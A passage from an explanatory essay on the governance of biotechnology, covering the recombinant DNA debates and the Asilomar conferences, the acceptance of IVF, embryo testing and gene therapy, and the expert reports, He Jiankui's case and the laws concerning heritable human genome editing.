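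The precaution also has to work. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that safety measures halve the chance of an outbreak. The measures would prevent half of the illness if each outbreak gave people a brief stomach ache, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would delay it by only about a month. Containment of this kind would do little about the worst dangers, so scientists who believed in those dangers should have wanted to stop the experiments altogether.

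People disagree about whether scientists should have known that the risks were low. In September 1974 the Harvard biologist Bernard Davis argued in a letter to Berg that natural selection would work against new laboratory organisms. Biologists also knew that mutant microbes were usually weak. These were good arguments, but they didn't rule out an exception. Grace could not determine whether the original fears had been reasonable.

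The pause itself is easy to defend. It covered two types of experiment for seven months, and scientists used the time to agree on precautions. Watson and Hogness complained mostly about the strict rules that followed, which lasted nearly four years. Further delay became harder to justify once the Falmouth meeting had dismissed a central fear.

### What the lack of accidents does not prove

Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. This does not prove that the precautions worked, because harmless experiments would have produced the same record without them. It also does not prove that all the feared experiments were harmless, since scientists deferred some of the most dangerous ones or did them only in special facilities.

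Later evidence suggests that the ordinary experiments were low-risk. There were still no known cases of harm after the rules were loosened. The Harvard geneticist George Church also told Grace that some of the weakened bacteria could survive better than scientists had believed, because they could live on nutrients from dead wild *E. coli*. If this safeguard was weaker than expected and still nobody was harmed, the organisms were probably not very dangerous.

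Scientists may also have missed minor harm. Berg and colleagues had recommended regular health checks for laboratory staff, including blood tests, but Krimsky says there were no surveillance programmes to find out whether the new organisms were infecting people. A few mild infections among technicians might have gone unnoticed, though an epidemic would have been obvious.

A record of accidents also does not cover deliberate misuse. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer dangerous microbes.

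### What the organisers left out

Baltimore announced on the first morning at Asilomar that the conference would not discuss human genetic engineering or biological weapons. The scientists considered whether dangerous organisms might escape from a laboratory, but not which uses of the technique would be right or who should decide.

In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that the scientists reduced a broad public question to the risks they understood best. If the only danger is an escaped microbe, containment is the obvious solution and microbiologists are the obvious people to design it. Someone who objects for another reason then seems to misunderstand the science, even if she understands it well and wants a different future.

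Few outsiders were at the Asilomar conference to object. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) was written by one of the four non-scientists who took part, whose job was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them for an accident. Science for the People, a group that included some molecular biologists, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer pause. The conference never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

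Berg and Baltimore limited the agenda because they had less than four days and thought genetic engineering of humans was still far off. Baltimore also said that scientists were not qualified to answer moral questions on behalf of everyone else. Both believed that the conference succeeded because it kept to science. A meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings might well have ended without any safety rules.

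This justifies limiting one conference, but the other questions still needed a forum of their own. Berg wrote that the organisers expected people to deal with them once they became "imminent and estimable". But by then people may already have invested in the technology, as with leaded petrol. Some scientists did try to act sooner on weapons. One working group called for a treaty against military use of the technique, and Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency asking whether the existing treaty on biological weapons covered it.

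Jasanoff and her co-authors think the narrow agenda also caused trouble later over genetically modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar had not discussed deliberately releasing modified organisms or the effects on farmers and trade. When companies later sold such crops, people in many countries destroyed test plots, boycotted the food and restricted imports from the United States. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) extends the argument to science in general, saying that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced distrust.

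It is hard to say how much of the distrust Asilomar caused. Medicines made with recombinant DNA followed the same conference and met less resistance than the crops did. Patients could see what they gained from insulin, while shoppers may have seen little benefit in a modified crop. The critics' stronger argument is that people outside science had a right to take part, because that would be true even if the public had never objected.

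### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy helped organise the meeting. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Campos told the participants that people remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways: as responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist exercise.

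This time the agenda included biological weapons, along with research on dangerous pathogens, artificial intelligence and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* also lists the economics of biotechnology and human flourishing among the topics. As in 1974, participants discussed worries about organisms that nobody had yet made, in this case mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

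The organisers invited many young researchers and tried to make the meeting diverse. Even so, Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) finds that speakers at the two conferences related to the public in some similar ways.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should not be the only people with a say in where science goes. He also doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 agreement. Very few people could do the work then, but the tools are now cheap and widely available. A meeting of 300 people today could include many more points of view than the original, but it would represent a much smaller share of the people able to do the experiments.

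## How did genetic intervention in humans become ordinary medicine?

Human genetic engineering seemed a distant prospect when Baltimore kept it off the agenda at Asilomar in 1975. But in England, the physiologist Robert Edwards had been growing human embryos in his laboratory for several years. IVF puts the embryo in a dish, where doctors can test it and might one day alter it, although IVF itself does not change genes. Most people now regard IVF as ordinary medicine, and the later techniques for choosing or changing a child's genes depend on it.

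### IVF

Edwards set out to prevent genetic disease, not to treat infertility. Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, finds that testing embryos was his main goal until 1968, when he met Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist with a long-standing interest in infertile patients. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, describe how the two men applied to Britain's Medical Research Council for a grant in 1971, naming both aims, and were turned down.

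Many doctors and scientists thought IVF would never work. In *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, a fellow researcher recalls a 1974 congress in Argentina where Edwards showed photographs of embryos he had grown. An eminent Cambridge professor said afterwards that the embryos were all dead. Other critics thought an overpopulated world didn't need more babies, and religious bodies objected too. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued that nobody could find out whether IVF was safe without experimenting on a child who had not agreed to the risk.

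Louise Brown was born healthy in July 1978 to a couple who had tried for years to conceive. Her birth showed that IVF could work, and it gave the public a family to think about instead of a laboratory. Theodosiou and Johnson say that suspicion of IVF began to wane after the first births. But her birth could not answer Ramsey's objection, because a good outcome does not show that the parents and doctors were entitled to take the risk.

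Britain had no law on IVF when Brown was born. A 1990 Act required clinics to be licensed and limited research on embryos to their first 14 days. By then doctors were already finding new uses for IVF. According to *Alignment, Anticipation, Adaptation, or Lagging Behind?*, they developed it for women with damaged fallopian tubes, then extended it to women who needed donated eggs, and later used related methods to preserve fertility before cancer treatment.

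*Reproductive health at crossroads* reports that many governments now subsidise IVF as birth rates fall, and that success rates have reached nearly 50 per cent. The complaint about overpopulation therefore lost its force largely because governments began to worry about having too few births, not because anyone refuted it. Undark reports that IVF accounted for 2.6 per cent of births in the United States in 2023, or about 96,000 babies. *From mouse embryo assay to bovine embryo assay* collects consultancies' estimates of the world market, which range from 21 to 35 billion dollars. The estimates vary so widely that they are probably best treated as rough guesses, but the industry is plainly large.

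### Testing embryos for disease

Scientists first determined the sex of rabbit embryos and transferred them successfully in 1968. For years afterwards, hardly anyone tried this with human embryos. Doctors could now test a fetus during pregnancy, which they found simpler and less troubling than IVF, and most research on testing embryos was on farm animals.

In 1984 a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing regulated research on human embryos, but many members of Parliament were hostile to the idea. A year later Enoch Powell, a prominent MP, came close to getting the research banned. Powell abhorred experiments on embryos, but he approved of testing them for inherited disease. Scientists campaigning for the research saw that testing divided their opponents, so they began to argue that it could not happen without the research. Powell asked them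 for evidence that anyone was working on embryo testing.

They had little to show him until late 1986, when researchers held two meetings on how to make embryo testing work. At the first, a geneticist described the polymerase chain reaction, a new way of copying a stretch of DNA many times so that a laboratory could test a very small sample. Edwards, who had thought that embryos could never supply enough cells, is said to have jumped up and danced around the room.

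In 1990, five days before the House of Commons voted on embryo research, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. The parents were at risk of passing on diseases that mainly affect boys. The team tested a cell from each embryo for DNA from the male Y chromosome and transferred only female embryos. The Commons voted to let embryo research continue. Winston claimed that the announcement had decisively altered opinion in Parliament. He had an interest in thinking so, but historians also credit embryo testing with a large part in the vote's outcome.

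Theodosiou and Johnson show that public attitudes influenced the development of embryo testing as well as adapting to it. Researchers pursued the technique partly because they needed an acceptable reason for embryo research.

In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for conditions that the regulator accepts as serious, and may not choose a child's sex for social reasons. The list of accepted conditions has grown to more than a thousand. The United States has no comparable federal law, and clinics there offer parents a choice of sex.

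### Gene therapy for patients

In the 1960s the scientists who talked most about changing human genes wanted to improve the species. In *The Human Gene Editing Debate*, the sociologist John Evans (2020) describes geneticists who feared that such talk would turn the public against their whole field. One of them explicitly proposed that colleagues say "gene therapy" instead of "genetic engineering", because the older phrase revolted people. In 1972 Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin used the new term in the title of an article on treating genetic disease, and it caught on.

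The new name did reflect a real difference, since Friedmann and Roblin were not proposing to breed a better species. Even Ramsey, one of the fiercest critics of genetic engineering, accepted treating sick individuals. He suggested calling it "genetic surgery", because nobody can perform surgery on a species. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters later examined 20 policy statements written around the world between 1980 and 1990, and found that all of them accepted somatic gene therapy for disease.

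By 1985 the American regulator would consider gene therapy trials if they were safe enough, but not proposals for heritable changes. The first approved trial for an inherited disease began in 1990. The patient was Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with almost no working immune system. Doctors removed some of her white blood cells, inserted a healthy copy of the faulty gene and returned the cells to her body. She also kept taking a drug for the condition, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene had helped.

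Evans points out that the first human trial of any treatment carries a high risk, which regulators can justify only for people who have a great deal to gain. Under ordinary research ethics, the public therefore first sees a new technique used where it is hardest to oppose, on patients such as gravely ill children, without anyone having to choose them for their public appeal.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that diet and drugs largely controlled. In 1999 he volunteered for a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died four days after the injection, from a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly told volunteers about earlier side effects, and the lead scientist had a financial interest in a company developing the technology. Regulators halted the university's gene-therapy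 trials. In another trial, two of the 11 patients treated for an immune disorder developed an illness like leukaemia.

These failures held the field back for years. People asked whether the virus was safe and whether the volunteers had known the risks, but they did not reopen the argument over whether doctors should change a patient's genes at all. This is good evidence that people had settled the moral question before the treatment worked.

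Effective treatments came later. CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, appeared in 2012. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them so that they make a fetal form of haemoglobin, and put them back. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a base-editing drug that a team in Philadelphia had designed for him alone.

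Price is a separate obstacle. Undark reports that gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, so a treatment can be approved and morally accepted while most people who need it go without. Gene therapy can also still be fatal. In 2022, a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died from an immune reaction to the virus in his CRISPR treatment, much as Gelsinger had 23 years earlier.

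The National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017) recommended using somatic editing only to treat or prevent disease and disability for the time being.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can kill a child or cause severe disability. In the Newcastle method, an embryologist moves the parents' nuclear DNA from their fertilised egg into a fertilised donor egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child gets nearly all their genes from the parents and a tiny share from the donor, which a daughter can pass on to her own children.

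Newspapers called children born through mitochondrial donation "three-parent babies". More serious critics doubted that anyone could know the long-term effects, said that affected women could use donated eggs instead, and warned that Parliament would be approving an inherited genetic change for the first time. Supporters included families such as that of Sharon Bernardi, who had lost seven children to mitochondrial disease. Britain spent several years on scientific reviews and a public consultation before MPs voted to allow the technique in February 2015, by 382 to 128.

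Official wording also mattered. The government accepted that descendants would inherit the change, but defined "genetic modification" to cover only nuclear DNA. Winston supported mitochondrial donation but objected to this definition. He said the procedure was obviously genetic modification, and that saying so would do more for public trust.

Use of the technique is tightly restricted. The regulator must approve each patient, only women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease qualify, and clinics may not alter the nuclear DNA. The Newcastle team did not report its first eight babies until July 2025, ten years after the vote. All were healthy at birth, but some carried low levels of the faulty DNA, so doctors will need to follow them for years. In the United States, the congressional ban on the drug regulator reviewing applications that involve edited embryos has in effect blocked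 this technique too.

### Selecting embryos for complex traits

A test for cystic fibrosis looks for faults in one gene, but height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease depend on thousands of small genetic differences, along with upbringing and chance. To predict these traits, a company uses large studies of adults to estimate the effect of each difference, then adds the effects together to get a polygenic score. It can then rank a couple's embryos by score.

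Critics doubt that parents can learn much from embryos' polygenic scores. Two embryos from the same parents differ less genetically than two strangers do, and a score based mostly on people of European descent works less well for others. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019, from the data then available, that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Scores have improved since, but a couple with three usable embryos can expect a smaller gain than a couple with ten. Other critics object to the aim itself, which they regard as privately purchased eugenics.

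Nobody has answered these objections the way Louise Brown's birth answered the doubts about IVF. But genetic testing became cheap, and companies such as Genomic Prediction, co-founded by the physicist Stephen Hsu, began to sell polygenic scores for embryos to people who were already having IVF. By 2026 some of these scores covered IQ and height. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had advised in 2024 against offering such scores as a clinical service, but its advice does not bind the companies. British clinics may not use the scores to select embryos. In the United States, the scores are therefore sold without the professional endorsement or broad moral agreement that somatic gene therapy had before its first trial.

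### Did each step lead to the next?

Evans describes several ways that accepting one practice can make another more likely. Some are practical. IVF clinics created the embryos that researchers learned to test, and the skills researchers gained from handling those embryos helped with mitochondrial donation. Laws can have the same effect. Parliament set up a regulator for IVF and embryo research in 1990, so 25 years later it could make that regulator responsible for approving mitochondrial donation instead of building a new system.

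Evans also thinks that once doctors had changed one person's genes, the idea of a genetically modified human seemed less strange and the next proposal faced less resistance. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the technology and the people in the debate were changing over the same years. The evidence about language is better, because the scientist who wanted to drop the phrase "genetic engineering" gave public fear as his reason, and the government published its definition of genetic modification.

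Professional guidance restricted doctors, but by listing the conditions for a trial, it also made clear how to get permission. The American regulator's 1985 decision ruled out heritable changes and gave researchers a route to the 1990 trial.

Sometimes, however, an accepted practice reduces demand for a more controversial one. Testing during pregnancy reduced interest in testing embryos for more than a decade. Evans says embryo testing then weakened the case for heritable editing, because most couples who carried a serious disease could already have a healthy child who was genetically theirs.

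### Why the line between patients and descendants held

Evans pictures the debate as a slope. At the top is curing a sick person, which nearly everyone approves of, and at the bottom is a society that designs people for their place in it, which few people want. People may still reach the bottom by small steps if they cannot explain why each new step differs from the last one they accepted.

A society that allows editing to prevent Alzheimer's disease at age 50 will struggle to forbid editing to prevent it at 51, because the two steps differ only in degree. Other steps differ in ways that seem to have no moral weight. Heart disease and breast cancer damage the body differently, but this is no reason to prevent one and not the other. Evans thinks academics and judges are especially likely to accept each further step, because their professions reward consistency.

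A barrier is therefore strong only if the things it separates are too different to be presented as the same. In the early 1970s the line between somatic and heritable changes met this condition, because people saw it as a line between treating a patient and altering the human species. A doctor could ask a patient for consent, and the effects of a mistake would end when the patient died, but nobody could ask the species for consent, and a mistake might spread through later generations. For religious thinkers such as Ramsey, redesigning humanity also meant taking over God's work.

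The line also suited scientists, because it protected the treatments they hoped to offer soon from the public's fear of treatments that scientists had no idea how to perform. This makes it harder to tell how far people respected the line for moral reasons. For most of the period nobody could have crossed it safely, so few people had reason to challenge it.

The line between treating disease and enhancing healthy people weakened sooner. At first "disease" meant a severe childhood illness caused by one gene, which was clearly different from a trait like high intelligence. Then geneticists found genes that slightly raise the risk of illness in old age, which made the boundary less clear. Some people with deafness or dwarfism also denied that they had a disease.

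### Why Evans thinks it has weakened

He attributes this partly to a change in who was arguing. In the 1970s the US government set up commissions on medical ethics, which needed values that almost any citizen would accept. They and the new profession of bioethics settled on respecting people's choices, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Arguments about nature or God's will did not fit, and many of the theologians who had made them left the debate.

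Genetically treating patients and altering embryos began to look alike under these newer values. Walters argued that correcting a faulty gene once, in an embryo, might be more efficient than treating each generation of patients, and that some brain diseases might be impossible to treat later. Once people pictured the embryo as a future patient, both interventions seemed to treat a sick individual. Others regarded any genetic change to an embryo as part of reproduction, and therefore the parents' decision.

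Embryo testing had also crossed the line against affecting what descendants inherit, and children had been born as a result. Parents who choose an embryo without a sickle cell gene affect their descendants' genes, if only slightly. Evans thinks people could then have drawn a new line between choosing among embryos that a couple could have conceived anyway and altering an embryo. He considers this a strong line because a couple's own genes limit what selection can achieve. Hardly anyone proposed it, since the debate about embryo testing was mostly about destroying embryos.

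CRISPR then removed the practical obstacle. The National Academies said in 2017 that trials of heritable editing could be permitted in future for serious conditions, and the organisers of a 2018 summit called for a "translational pathway" towards such trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (2021), Evans, who sat on the committee behind the 2017 report, treats the barrier as having fallen. *Are we ready?* (Medical Xpress, 2021) quotes him as writing that the distinction "has lost its power" in the debates that most influence American and British policy.

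The remaining limits are "speed bumps", he argues in an essay for OUPblog (2020). A rule that editing must be safe forbids it only until it is safe. A rule that it must serve health depends on what counts as health, and the World Health Organization's definition includes complete social wellbeing. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers safety as a permanent limit, but many people reasonably intend it as a condition to be met before editing goes ahead.

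### Was each step judged on its merits?

Defenders of these techniques can accept most of Evans's history but deny that it shows a slide down a slippery slope. On their view, if correcting a gene in an adult and correcting it in an embryo relieve the same suffering, consistency is a good reason to allow both. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016) take this approach in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*. They conclude that the objections to heritable editing for preventing disease fail, and that the moral case for pursuing it is stronger than the case against. Evans himself rejects the crude slippery-slope argument that accepting one practice commits a society to the next, since people can stop and reconsider.

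Britain's Parliament argued about embryo research for six years before the 1990 vote, and mitochondrial donation went through its own reviews, so neither decision seems to have slipped through unnoticed. But these reviews don't fully answer the worry about gradual change, because the standard of judgement was changing too. A commission that leaves out arguments about nature or God's will may weigh a proposal carefully and still reach a different answer from the one Ramsey's generation would have given. Whether that is progress or loss depends on whether those arguments were any good, which Evans, as a sociologist, does not try to settle.

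Several limits have also lasted. British clinics still may not choose a child's sex for social reasons. Approved gene therapies treat disease, although Friedmann's generation knew that the same methods might one day enhance healthy people. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and forbids them if the aim is to change what descendants inherit (discussed in Hildt, 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*). Hunt reports that national bans on heritable editing also remain widespread.

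Evans counts a barrier as fallen when most participants in the ethical debate agree that it has. By that test, he may be right that the barrier between treating patients and altering their descendants has fallen, but legislators can keep a barrier long after academics have abandoned it. The UK Parliament made an exception in 2015 for one group of diseases and has not since extended it to edited embryos.

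## Has the line against heritable editing held?

Since 2015, expert committees have said five times that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. One scientist did it anyway, and most national laws against it have stayed in place. But the committees, which at first asked whether anyone should do this at all, later put much of their effort into describing how to do it properly.

### The 2015 summit

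In the spring of 2015 a Chinese team published the first attempt to edit human embryos with CRISPR, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, knew the paper was coming. She and other American scientists called for a voluntary, temporary halt to using the technique on the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos), according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats*, a review of the debate. The signatories included Berg and Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

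Baltimore chaired the organising committee of an international summit in Washington that December. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee wrote that any clinical use of heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee also wanted the question revisited regularly as science and opinion changed.

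This was effectively a pause, though the committee did not call it one. The second condition gave the public something like a veto, because even a perfectly safe edit would have needed public agreement. However, the committee did not say whose agreement counted or how to tell whether consensus existed, which made the condition easy for researchers to ignore and for a later committee to drop.

### The 2017 report

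Fourteen months later, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted", though only after much more research. Its report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), lists ten criteria. Researchers could edit embryos only to prevent a serious disease, and only if the parents had no reasonable alternative. They could change only a gene with a convincing link to the disease, and only into a version already common in healthy people. They would also need plans to follow the children and later generations, and regulators would need a reliable way to stop the technique spreading to other uses.

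None of the ten criteria required societal consensus. The committee instead asked for "broad ongoing participation and input by the public", a much weaker condition, because a government can collect people's views and then do what most of them oppose.

Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist who had sat on the 2015 committee, asked in *Human Germline Genome Editing* (Baylis, 2017) how the academies had moved heritable editing from "irresponsible" to "permissible" so quickly. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council noticed the same shift, with experts going from calling heritable editing impermissible as long as the risks were unknown to calling it permissible if the risks were known.

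The two versions rule out the same experiments today, but they differ in who has to justify their position. Under the first, a scientist who wants to proceed has to argue against a prohibition. Under the second, she has to complete a checklist, and anyone who objects for a reason not on the list has to explain why it should matter.

People read the report differently. The Innovative Genomics Institute's *U.S. National Academies’ Gene Editing Recommendations* took its "bottom line" from the committee's remark that caution does not mean prohibition. *Science* described the report as a yellow light and Ars Technica as a green one, according to *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*. Marcy Darnovsky, who ran a campaign group critical of heritable editing, also called it a green light in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling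 and Disappointing"*.

The committee had expected some of this, writing that supporters might see its criteria as responsible science, while opponents might find them strict enough to prevent every trial. Allowing both readings helped people who disagreed to accept the same text, but it left unsettled whether anyone should go ahead.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. During IVF, his team injected CRISPR into the eggs along with the sperm, aiming to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The team transferred edited embryos to two women. In November 2018, He announced that one had given birth to twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana. The other woman later had one child.

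The girls did not need the edit, because doctors already had ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Experts pointed this out immediately, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* reports that the couples received IVF, care and allowances worth about 40,000 dollars, and that nobody explained to them the technical terms or the other ways of preventing infection. Chinese authorities found that the team had also falsified regulatory paperwork, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*.

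In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about 430,000 dollars, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). One colleague got two years and another got 18 months with probation. The offence was illegal medical practice, and *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* notes that the court found none of the three had a doctor's licence. On that reasoning, a licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict.

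### Did the expert reports give him permission?

A researcher who wanted to go ahead could easily have read the 2017 report as permission. The committee had accepted that trials could be justified, listed the conditions, and admitted that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were vague. No international body had the power to check whether a researcher had met the conditions.

He Jiankui's experiment did not meet the committee's criteria. The families had alternatives, he disabled a working gene instead of correcting a faulty one, and he worked in secret. The court attributed the experiment to the pursuit of "fame and profit", according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. Firmer wording might not have stopped him, since his team was willing to falsify documents.

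He Jiankui defended his work as an ethical form of gene therapy, and he had drawn up his own ethical principles, some of which he then broke. Conditional permission is most likely to encourage someone who wants to be thought responsible and who judges for himself whether he has been. The reports did not authorise his experiment, but they made it easier for him to think of it as premature rather than forbidden.

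The summit organisers' first reaction had a similar weakness. They learned of the twins just before their second meeting, in Hong Kong. In the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), they noted that many groups had already published guidance on conducting such trials, citing the 2017 report as an example.

Two days later they condemned the experiment. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) lists the experiment's faults, including the poor medical justification and the failure to protect the people involved. The organisers again called clinical use irresponsible for the time being, but they also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps from laboratory research to trials in people. They no longer asked for broad consensus, and they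 expected public acceptance to vary from country to country.

Campaigners protested in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) that He had violated the 2015 condition of broad consensus. They were right, but by then the organisers had stopped using that condition.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen researchers from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making gene-edited babies. Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, was the lead author. The others included Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. They proposed that each country voluntarily pledge not to allow such births for about five years, while scientists improved the tools and the public debated whether to use them. Each country would then decide for itself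 what to do.

Alta Charo, who had helped organise the 2018 summit, thought only "a dictionary" separated the call for a five-year global ban from the earlier statements. Berg told Science News that the difference was mostly semantic but that it mattered (*Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*). Two summits had called the experiment irresponsible and He Jiankui had done it anyway, so Berg wanted scientists to state plainly that nobody should do it.

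The proposal also gave governments a task and set a rough time period, whereas the summit committees had mainly addressed scientists and doctors. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the US government supported the proposal. Doudna declined to sign, saying that it was "effectively just rehashing" several years of discussion, and continued to work with the academies.

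Science News reported that the academies' leaders supported the idea of a moratorium, but their own statement is more guarded. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they shared the concerns behind the call but did not call for a moratorium themselves. Their main response was to announce an international commission to define standards for deciding whether to permit a proposed trial.

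Three months later the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he planned to implant edited embryos, according to Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing*. Rebrikov first chose the same gene as He Jiankui, then switched to one linked to inherited hearing loss. His announcement supports critics who doubted that the word "moratorium" would deter anyone, though it also gave regulators a chance to object, which He Jiankui had avoided doing.

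### The 2020 report and its critics

In January 2020 a group of scholars and campaigners called for a "course correction" in the debate, in *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020). They argued that going ahead with heritable editing would abandon a restraint that the United Nations had endorsed and that more than 50 countries required by law. Governments had adopted these prohibitions to protect children and human equality and to prevent a new eugenics, so better editing tools alone would not remove the reasons for them.

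The commission reported that September. Its members wrote that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which nobody could yet do. They said that each country would need extensive public debate before anyone there used heritable editing, and that they were not judging whether anyone should ever use a safe method.

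The commission then set out who might qualify, according to the National Academies' summary. Doctors could treat only diseases caused by a single gene that lead to severe illness or early death. They could not edit and transfer an embryo that was already free of the disease, because it would bear the risk without any benefit. The parents had to have no chance, or a very poor one, of having an unaffected child who was genetically theirs. The commission defined a very poor chance as one where at most 25 per cent of their embryos were expected to be unaffected and at least one attempt at embryo testing had failed.

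Biopolitical Times' *Genome-Edited Babies* said the report implicitly concluded that this pathway exists. The complaint is a little unfair to the commissioners, who wrote that a pathway's existence does not mean that anyone should take it. Scientists also have to define safety before anybody can regulate it. But by the end of 2020, the answer to how heritable editing should be done was precise to a percentage, while nobody was responsible for organising the public debate that was supposed to decide whether to do it.

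### Firmer statements in 2023 and 2025

At the third summit, in London, the organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) does not repeat the 2018 call for a pathway towards trials. It says that any use must at least meet reasonable standards of safety and effectiveness, be legal, and be rigorously overseen. The organisers also thought the public debate about whether to use the technology was unfinished.

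The tone was harsher than in 2018, so acceptance has not grown steadily. However, consensus was not restored as a minimum condition, and a country could legalise heritable editing with a narrow parliamentary vote. According to Inf'OGM, a French organisation that follows genetic modification, campaigners at the summit were disappointed by how little anyone discussed the values at stake.

In May 2025 three gene- and cell-therapy bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. The moratorium's length matched a forecast by Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the bodies, who said that scientists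 lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe and would lack them for at least ten years.

The three bodies also represent people who develop and sell somatic treatments, and they warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. They would therefore have a reason to support the line even if they had no moral objection to crossing it, though this doesn't make their objections wrong.

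They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies interested in editing embryos. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny recognition to anyone pursuing heritable editing outside the existing rules.

### What the law forbids

Counts of the countries that prohibit heritable editing vary widely. Lander and colleagues counted about 30 in 2019, Andorno and colleagues more than 50 in 2020, and Hunt gives 70 in 2026, close to the 75 in the 2020 survey of 96 countries. The larger counts probably include more countries and more kinds of rule, so the increase doesn't mean that dozens of countries passed new bans in that period.

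The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, is binding only on the countries that ratify it. Twenty-nine countries had done so by 2020, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom had not.

In the United States, Congress bars the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), from using federal money to review applications for trials of heritable editing. The 2017 committee cited the version of this restriction in a spending act that Congress passed in December 2015, two weeks after the first summit. The restriction expires with each spending act unless Congress renews it, and the committee was already considering what should happen if it lapsed.

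This arrangement has stopped trials without requiring Congress to decide what is wrong with them. It also prevents the FDA from evaluating even a careful proposal for a couple with no alternative. If Congress dropped the restriction from a future spending act, the FDA would have to start judging such proposals with little experience.

The survey also found 21 countries without a prohibition and left out about half the world's countries, so the "genome-editing tourism" that Charo fears is still possible. National bans do little to prevent this unless governments also punish citizens who go abroad for the procedure, or the clinics that refer them.

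### The 2026 embryo studies

CRISPR in its original form cuts both strands of DNA, and in human embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. In 2026, teams at Columbia University and the University of Cambridge tried base editing, which avoids cutting both strands. Both teams used embryos that IVF patients had donated for research.

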